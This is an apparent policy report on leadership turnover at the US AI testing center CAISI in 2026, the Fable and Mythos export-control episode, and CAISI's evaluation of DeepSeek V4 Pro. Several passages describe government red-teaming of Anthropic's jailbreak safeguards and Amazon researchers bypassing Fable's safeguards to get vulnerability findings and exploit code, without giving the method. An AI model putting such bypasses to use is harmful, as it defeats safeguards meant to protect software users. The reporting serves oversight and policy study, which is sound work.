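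The administration's decisions seem to fit hostility toward one company better than a general rule against conflicts of interest. Christiano kept his job despite his years at OpenAI. Sacks received ethics waivers for current stakes in AI companies, a more direct conflict than a former salary.

A reasonable counterargument is that Christiano was not the director and OpenAI was not in a legal battle with the government. Almost any administration would hesitate to put a recent employee of its opponent in charge of testing that opponent's products. But Commerce knew about the lawsuits when it picked Burns, so this was a reason not to choose him in the first place.

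The episode may also have made the next search harder. A researcher who leaves an AI company for CAISI gives up a large salary and possibly equity. After April, they also had to consider that the White House might object to the experience that qualified them for the job. No survey or named candidate shows that this deterred anyone, but Transformer wrote that a law making CAISI permanent could help it attract talent by giving it stability.

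Britain's institute got around the problem in September 2025 by appointing an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency. Someone with that background knows the technology and the security questions without having worked for a company under test. The NSA would be the obvious American source of similar candidates, but the Commerce Department chose a science administrator already on its staff.

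### Fall's career in government science

Fall had spent much of his career at the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy. He ran its international liaison office in 2012 and 2013 and was then deputy director of research. He returned as acting chief scientist from 2017 to 2018, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He also worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was assistant director for defense programs and led work on national security and international affairs.

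Fall worked at the Energy Department from 2018 to 2021. He started as second-in-command and acting director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, which funds risky early work on energy technology. He then directed the Office of Science, a much larger organization that funds basic research and oversees national laboratories with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

He then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies, as vice president for applied sciences. Cooper (2024) reported that he led five of its innovation centers, covering acquisition, economics, enterprise strategy, transportation, and the life, physical and health sciences. Bennet says he spent three years there, while MeriTalk, relying on his LinkedIn profile, reported nearly four.

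More importantly, MeriTalk listed MITRE as Fall's most recent employer, while Bennet says he was senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce immediately before he took over CAISI. If Bennet is right, the department filled the vacancy with someone who already worked there and whom its leaders knew. That would explain how it could name a replacement on the same day that, by the Post's account, Burns lost the job.

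Fall did not have the conflict of interest that Burns's critics could point to. He had run research organizations far larger than CAISI and understood national security work. None of his earlier posts was mainly about AI, so he would have had to rely on Christiano and the rest of the staff for technical judgments. That is normal for the head of a research agency, but it left CAISI without a director who could win arguments about models through his own expertise.

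### Three months at CAISI

Few of CAISI's actions between April and July can be traced to Fall. On May 1 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Four days later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the government's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The evaluation and the report both came within two weeks of his selection, so the center's staff must have done most of the evaluation before he arrived. Sriram Krishnan, who had helped broker the agreements, has a better claim to credit for them than Fall does.

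Later that month, Commerce took down the section of its website that described the three agreements, without saying why, according to Transformer. Fall's role in that decision, if any, is not known.

The order to stop publishing became public on June 9, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the testing unit. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter on June 26 (Budd, 2026). He argued that publication helps other researchers and that CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models had been valuable. He also supported a role for the NSA in testing and asked the administration to let it work with CAISI.

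Budd addressed his letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. He copied four other senior officials and the head of the NSA, but not Fall. The omission suggests that Budd thought the decision about CAISI's publications was up to people well above its director. It was not a snub, since senators usually write to the heads of departments and offices.

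Fall was more visible in mid-June, during the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials reportedly briefed him on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline. He then held technical meetings with the company and other administration officials, but CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decision to impose export controls. Mitchell later quoted an Anthropic statement that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though Anthropic had an obvious interest in quoting the most favorable verdict it could.

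The center was still publishing in July, when it and the British institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But he complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's AI Action Plan. Fall resigned in July too, so it is unclear how involved he was in the assessment.

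### A resignation without a reason

Mitchell and Axios both reported Fall's resignation on Monday, July 20. Mitchell cited two people familiar with the matter, and Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the resignation to Axios. Neither article quoted Fall. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relayed a CNBC report in which the Commerce Department again confirmed the resignation without explaining it.

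An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, which is the closest thing to an official explanation for his exit. If so, his departure was routine, and he was keeping the office running while the department looked for someone else.

Commerce's April statements do not support that. A spokesman told Mitchell that Fall "has been selected to serve as the next Director" of CAISI, and praised him as the kind of scientific leader who would put the country ahead of all others in testing advanced AI. NIST confirmed the appointment to MeriTalk about a week later. In the statements quoted in these articles, no one called him acting or interim director or mentioned a continuing search. The department did use such a label in July, when it announced that NIST director Arvind Raman would be "Acting CAISI Director".

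Other facts make the official's claim more plausible. Commerce needed someone quickly after dropping Burns, and it chose one of its own staff, who had no background in testing AI. NIST was waiting for a new director, and it would have made sense to let that person help choose a permanent head for CAISI. An official might have told Fall privately that he would be in charge for a few months, while the department gave him the full title so that companies and other agencies would take him seriously.

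The official also said that Raman had spent the past several weeks reviewing candidates. Raman took his oath on June 30, 20 days before Fall resigned, so the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, or even earlier. This shows that Commerce was planning to replace Fall before the public knew he was leaving, but not that it had planned to since April. The department would also have started a search in early July if Fall had recently given notice, or if Raman had decided that he wanted someone else.

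The claim that the job was always temporary may be true but is unproven. The department had a motive to make it, because CAISI had just lost its second leader in three months and an arrangement that ended on schedule looks better than another failed appointment. Bennet reported the next day that officials had understood the appointment as interim from the outset, but this doesn't independently confirm the claim, because Bennet was relying on the Axios report and cited no other official.

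### Other explanations for Fall's exit

Khanna wrote near the start of his August letter that Fall had resigned. But in his list of questions, he told Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, and asked for the justification.

The sources in Khanna's footnote do not support this claim about Fall. One is the Wall Street Journal article of June 9, published almost six weeks before Fall resigned. Another is the analysis in Transformer, which describes Fall as the current head of CAISI and discusses only Burns's removal. The footnote also refers back to a Wired article about Kimi K3. Khanna's staff probably merged the two cases by mistake, though the White House may have pushed Fall out too.

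It would be understandable if Fall left out of frustration. During his three months, Commerce took down the description of CAISI's testing agreements, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and the White House reportedly became more involved in managing it. Trump's June 2 order on frontier models assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of cyber capabilities. Budd listed the three in his letter because he worried about what the order would mean for CAISI. A director with Fall's experience would have noticed that important work was going to other agencies.

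But no one, named or unnamed, has reported that Fall resigned for this reason, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Transformer wrote that CAISI was continuing its research and was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models that the White House was preparing, so Fall would have been leaving just as the center stood to regain some influence. He may, however, have considered that promise empty, or have agreed to leave before anyone made it.

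Raman's arrival may be the simplest explanation for Fall's resignation, which came less than three weeks after Raman took the oath. New agency heads often want their own people in important posts, and CAISI attracted more political attention than any other part of NIST. This would also fit a version of the official explanation in which Fall had agreed to stay until NIST had a director. As with the theory about frustration, the evidence is only circumstantial.

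Fall's next job is only weak evidence of why he left. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), a Washington research institute, announced on October 13 that he had joined its Economic Security and Technology Department as vice president. That was almost three months after he resigned. If he had left CAISI for this job, he would probably have started sooner, although research institutes can take a long time to hire. The move does show that he stayed in Washington policy work, unlike the two White House advisers who went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

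Reporters had not settled the matter by the autumn. An Associated Press story published on ABC News on November 8 cited two former government officials on CAISI's new relationship with the White House. Its only information about Fall was that he had resigned after a few months.

### Raman takes over

Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer announced in July that Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI" and also serve as its acting director. Raman had been NIST's director for less than three weeks when he took on the second job.

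As head of NIST, Raman was already responsible for CAISI, so no one had to find another temporary replacement or explain the center's work to an outsider. He also outranked Fall and had the authority of a Senate-confirmed official, which could help in disputes with other agencies.

The director of CAISI normally works under the director of NIST, but Raman now held both positions. He had to divide his time between a small testing center and a national agency whose work ranges from cybersecurity to neutron research. CAISI had lost the one senior official whose only job was to run it and argue for it. Axios noted that the vacancy came while the administration was still debating its next steps on AI standards and oversight.

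The department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks, but in early November Raman was still filling in.

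## Federal oversight of frontier models during the turnover

The government twice changed its approach to frontier models while Fall ran CAISI. On June 2, Trump asked companies to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, although government testers had worked on at least one of them before its launch.

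### How testing worked

CAISI tested American models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, and Axios reported in May 2026 that the center had renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

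Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, and CAISI can continue testing it afterwards. The developer may also supply a version with reduced or missing safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and testers who see only refusals can judge the safeguards but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

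CAISI tests the safeguards as well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave CAISI and the British AI Security Institute several early versions of its system for blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Government testers attacked the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various weaknesses before and after release, which helped Anthropic strengthen the system.

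The results of CAISI's tests go to the company and to officials elsewhere in the government. Participation is voluntary, and each company decides whether to sign an agreement, which models to submit and whether to fix the flaws that testers find. If a company refuses, CAISI can only raise its concerns with a more powerful official. In 2026 that meant Lutnick, whose department controlled export licenses, or the president.

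Outsiders know little about the tests. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Starting on July 9, TechCrunch repeatedly asked the Commerce Department and NIST how CAISI evaluated language models and received no reply, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story. CAISI was also ordered to stop publishing its model reviews, perhaps only temporarily. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the June 2 order.

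### The June 2 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private, 12 days after he called off the signing ceremony for a stronger draft. The order assigned the review of frontier models to the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review system.

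*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, assigned two tasks. The first was to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company could ask whether a model it was building was above the threshold. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company could help choose these partners, who would get the model early, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

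The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A company could therefore skip the whole process without violating the order.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The three lead officials only had to consult the commerce secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST. NIST had no confirmed director for almost half of the 60 days, but the drafters probably chose the NSA for its knowledge of hacking and its ability to do classified work, not because of vacancies at Commerce. The order covers only cyber capabilities. It set up no new process for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and that testing remained part of CAISI's work.

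The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order came with no new money. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, was more positive. Its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), written by a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" but accepted that some would disagree with the 30-day period.

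### Fable and Mythos go offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

The US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks many forbidden abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. Anthropic later said the government had explicitly approved the launch. But no law gave any official the power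 to approve a model, so an approval could not protect the company if someone more senior changed their mind.

Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already tense. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat.

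On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions and told him a letter imposing export controls was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realized Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called back. Lutnick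 told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., less than four days after its public release.

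### Who decided, and on what evidence

Trump gave the instruction and Lutnick signed the letter. Transformer attributed the decision to a contest among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, who had already left his White House job. Lutnick seems to have had less influence than his signature suggests. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions included Jeffrey Kessler, who ran Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and three White House aides, but not Fall.

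The administration gave several reasons for the controls. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, but only verbally. Some complained about the company's attitude and said it had failed to "honor" the June 2 order. That complaint was weak, because the order was ten days old and the agencies had another seven weeks to design the framework that Anthropic had supposedly ignored.

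Kessler gave the administration's most detailed public defense at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own assessment of what could happen if the model spread. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

The timing makes it doubtful that CAISI supplied the evidence, although Kessler's answer suggests it did. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and the demand to take the models down. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer judged that those evaluations had little influence on what happened. If CAISI had found a danger serious enough to justify withdrawing Fable, it is hard to see why the government let the launch go ahead on June 9.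 A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention. Those tests may have confirmed that Amazon's method worked, but no official has published a finding that the method made Fable more dangerous than other models already on sale.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic said it had set Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin for error, and that Amazon's method had bypassed the safeguards only within this margin.

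Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending a system, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls.

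The administration also had a reasonable argument for pausing the release while CAISI and the NSA investigated. Fable had the same abilities as Mythos behind safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards mattered more than the same flaw in a weaker model. Amazon's method produced only minor results, but on Friday afternoon officials could not be sure that nobody would extend it. This argument does not explain why the government gave Anthropic so little information about the threat.

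Commerce's legal position was also uncertain. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, but the controls applied to foreign nationals from every country. BIS has also traditionally treated an export as the transfer of something like source code, and Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model itself. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But its own rules exempt some software that people can reverse-engineer with effort, which weakens that reply.

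Kessler confirmed the controls had not gone through an interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter. So the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses, did not have to sign off.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick which government offices, contractors or outside evaluators prepared the technical evaluations behind the controls. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office released, they also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models by the same standard. Kessler's mention of CAISI a month later answered only part of the first question.

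### How the models came back

CAISI had more influence over how the controls ended. Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the meeting. Over the next two weeks, the company's engineers also dealt with the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos.

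TechCrunch, in Сизов's version, reported that CAISI was not central to the affair, while Axios reported that Fall was holding technical meetings. These reports can both be right, since no account shows Fall taking part in the decision to impose the controls, but he and his staff worked on the technical problem afterwards.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. This is the clearest known case in 2026 of CAISI's testers affecting when the public could use a model. But the testers had this influence only because Lutnick had already blocked the release. In May, Anthropic could have launched without following the same advice.

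Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block Amazon's method. It stopped the method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had praised its safeguards, which seems at odds with the official's account of a rejected fix. The researchers may have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted Anthropic to close this gap. CAISI published nothing about the case, so the main evidence of what it concluded is Anthropic's one-sentence summary and an anonymous official's recollection.

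Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, but kept the restrictions on Fable. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

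At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to go beyond the terms of the June 2 order. It said it would give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside government evaluators, and it would set aside computing power for government testing. It also called for binding regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

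OpenAI had a similar experience, though it received no letter. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported, and the release was still on hold in early July. OpenAI said the government's reviews were not sustainable. Transformer wrote that CAISI was also only peripherally involved in delaying and later approving this model.

The June 2 framework remained formally voluntary, but the threat of government restrictions now gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In June, a person familiar with the matter had already called the process a "de-facto licensing regime", though an ordinary license would come with published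 criteria and a deadline for the decision.

### Gold Eagle

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies and open-source projects report flaws to the program, which coordinates checks of the reports and ranks them by urgency. It is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning by organizations that use AI to search the same code. The White House said the program had already begun receiving reports.

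The announcement named the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It did not mention CAISI. Both Сизов and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* listed the Commerce Department among the participants and presented CAISI's absence as a sign that it had lost influence. But the White House did not name Commerce, the department that houses CAISI, either.

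CAISI was left out because the June 2 order directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Trump signed the order seven weeks before Fall resigned, so the vacancy cannot explain the omission. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and government offices use, while CAISI measures what AI models can do. CAISI's knowledge of which models are best at finding flaws would have been useful to the program, but CAISI lost none of its existing work by being left out.

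### What critics and defenders said

The claim that turnover weakened oversight came mostly from journalists. The Next Web wrote that Fall's exit removed an experienced official when the White House had no clear focal point for AI policy, and that each new release widened the gap between what companies shipped and what the government could check. The Information named turnover as one of several causes of the problems with Trump's AI agenda. NDTV described CAISI as "on the sidelines" of the administration's biggest AI decisions. These are plausible interpretations, but The Next Web and NDTV cited no expert to support them and gave no example of a test that CAISI delayed or canceled because it lacked a director.

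Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, saw further signs of chaos. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made a broader argument in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, published on June 16, 2026, between Burns's removal and Fall's resignation. It said the administration's "gutting of agencies", contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. The argument is much more about lost staff and inconsistent decisions than about who ran CAISI. Events that week supported it, as the government had announced a voluntary system and then used compulsion after a warning from an investor in the company.

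Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, was more concerned about what CAISI could do. He told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the British institute does, since the frontier companies are American.

Lawmakers mostly objected to the process. At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, said the Anthropic case raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. The hearing took place days before Fall resigned, so it did not address his exit. Ro Khanna was unusual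 among lawmakers in directly challenging the changes of director, which he did in an August letter to Lutnick.

The administration said little in defense of the turnover, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment on Fall's resignation, according to Quartz (2026). It defended its oversight more strongly. Kessler told the House committee that the government independently assesses frontier models, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A White House official told Axios in June that innovation was the administration's top priority but that "our hands were tied".

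The system arguably worked in the end, since the government learned of a flaw, brought its experts together, made the company repair it and let the product return within three weeks. A source told Axios that Washington had moved faster and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the flaw was minor. If so, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product for little gain in safety. The speed also depended on senior officials dropping other work, which they could not do for every new model.

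### Whether turnover weakened the testing

Turnover at CAISI could have weakened oversight only if the director's role mattered to the testing, test results affected decisions, and the vacancies interrupted the work.

CAISI's testing seems to have depended little on its director, since a small technical office with experienced staff can run tests for months without a permanent head. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI continued to test and study frontier models as it had since the Biden administration. In September 2025, when it had no publicly prominent director, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which Budd cited in his letter as an example of its useful work.

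A director has less influence over the testing itself than over funding, recruitment and whether the results reach people who can use them. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and nobody at CAISI had comparable access to Trump. A respected director who stayed for years might have gained some. Neither Burns nor Fall stayed long enough, so the turnover probably deprived CAISI of a chance to become more influential. But the administration preferred to settle these matters among a few senior officials, and it is impossible to know whether anyone could have used that chance.

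Test results shaped only some decisions. They did not stop the launch of Fable on June 9, and there is little sign that they led to the controls three days later. In the second half of June, however, CAISI's objections forced Anthropic to make further changes. Fall had been in office for seven weeks when officials sent the letter, and the staff were at work, so a vacancy did not keep CAISI out of the decision. Still, a newly confirmed director with strong backing might have persuaded officials to wait for a proper test first.

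The claim that vacancies interrupted the work has the least support. Commerce announced Fall's selection on the day that Burns reportedly lost the job, and Raman took over as soon as Fall resigned. The year's two most visible setbacks to CAISI's public role, the removal of the web page about its new agreements and the order to stop publishing, came while Fall was director. Politicians or their staff made those decisions, and filling a post would not have prevented them.

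Turnover in the White House may have done more harm than turnover at CAISI. Jassy took Amazon's warning to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing. Sacks had been gone for 11 weeks, and Krishnan had announced his exit five days before the call. With a trusted AI coordinator in the White House, the warning might have gone to that person first and then to CAISI for a quick check. This is speculation. Jassy may have preferred Bessent anyway, because Bessent had been one of the first officials to worry about Mythos. Sacks also still took part in the argument from outside.

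### A center without power

The rival explanation is that CAISI would have been weak under any director because it had no binding authority. The June 2 order gave the main decisions to the NSA, and BIS was responsible for the export controls. This explanation accounts for most of what happened between April and July, including events while Fall was firmly in office.

CAISI's lack of legal power only partly explains its limited influence. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer found that it had more influence across its government. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. The comparison is not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported flaws that it or the companies kept confidential. The British institute's larger budget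 and staff, and its testers' closer ties to the prime minister, seem to have partly made up for its lack of legal power. CAISI did not have these advantages, and frequent changes of director made them harder to obtain.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million for it, the most that House budget rules allowed. Bullock thought this would let the center do its existing work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would also protect CAISI from a commerce secretary who wanted to abolish it, but it would not require companies to submit models. It calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

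A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private organizations to audit frontier models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft had little chance of passing in that Congress because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

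### Hassabis's proposal for an industry body

In July, after Anthropic's models had returned, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for an independent, industry-led standards body to oversee frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business.

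Sizov described this as the mission the government created CAISI for. That is true of the technical work, since CAISI already develops standards and evaluates models, as NDTV noted, but CAISI was never meant to discipline anyone. FINRA can punish brokerages because federal law requires most of those that deal with the public to join it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. An AI body without similar laws would depend on the companies' consent, as CAISI does.

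An industry body could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and hire someone like Burns without asking the White House. Companies could also agree on the tests in advance, which would make a surprise like the one on June 12 less likely if the government accepted the results. But the companies being tested would pay the testers, and the largest could write standards that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Hassabis runs one of the companies the body would oversee.

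The proposal would not necessarily replace CAISI, because the government would still have to check that the industry's tests were honest, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. The Obernolte and Trahan draft gives CAISI a role of this kind, in which private auditors examine the models and CAISI decides who may audit. CAISI would need enough expert staff of its own to recognize a bad audit.

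## What the departures meant for competition with China

Officials who decide how strictly to treat American AI companies need to know how far Chinese models trail American ones. Holding an American model back for a month of tests would use up half of a two-month lead, but only a twelfth of a one-year lead. Officials also need to know what risks a Chinese model might pose to the companies and agencies that run it. CAISI studies both questions, and its findings can affect purchases as well as policy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies may buy.

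CAISI is in a stronger position to test Chinese models than American ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can download and test them without the developer's consent.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

On May 1, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI staff ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. They used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

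| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
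| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns the difference into a probability, so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

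A 200-point lead on CAISI's scale roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the Chinese model did worst.

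CAISI also compared the cost of finishing a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Prices per token, the unit of text that AI companies bill for, can suggest a much larger saving, but they don't account for how many tokens a model uses. Straight Arrow News reported that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, against roughly $4 for comparable American ones.

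### Doubts about the measurements

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, and nearly matched it on GPQA-Diamond. It fell well behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The last two use tasks that are not public, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but also stops outsiders from checking the results. On the hacking challenges, CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of its score.

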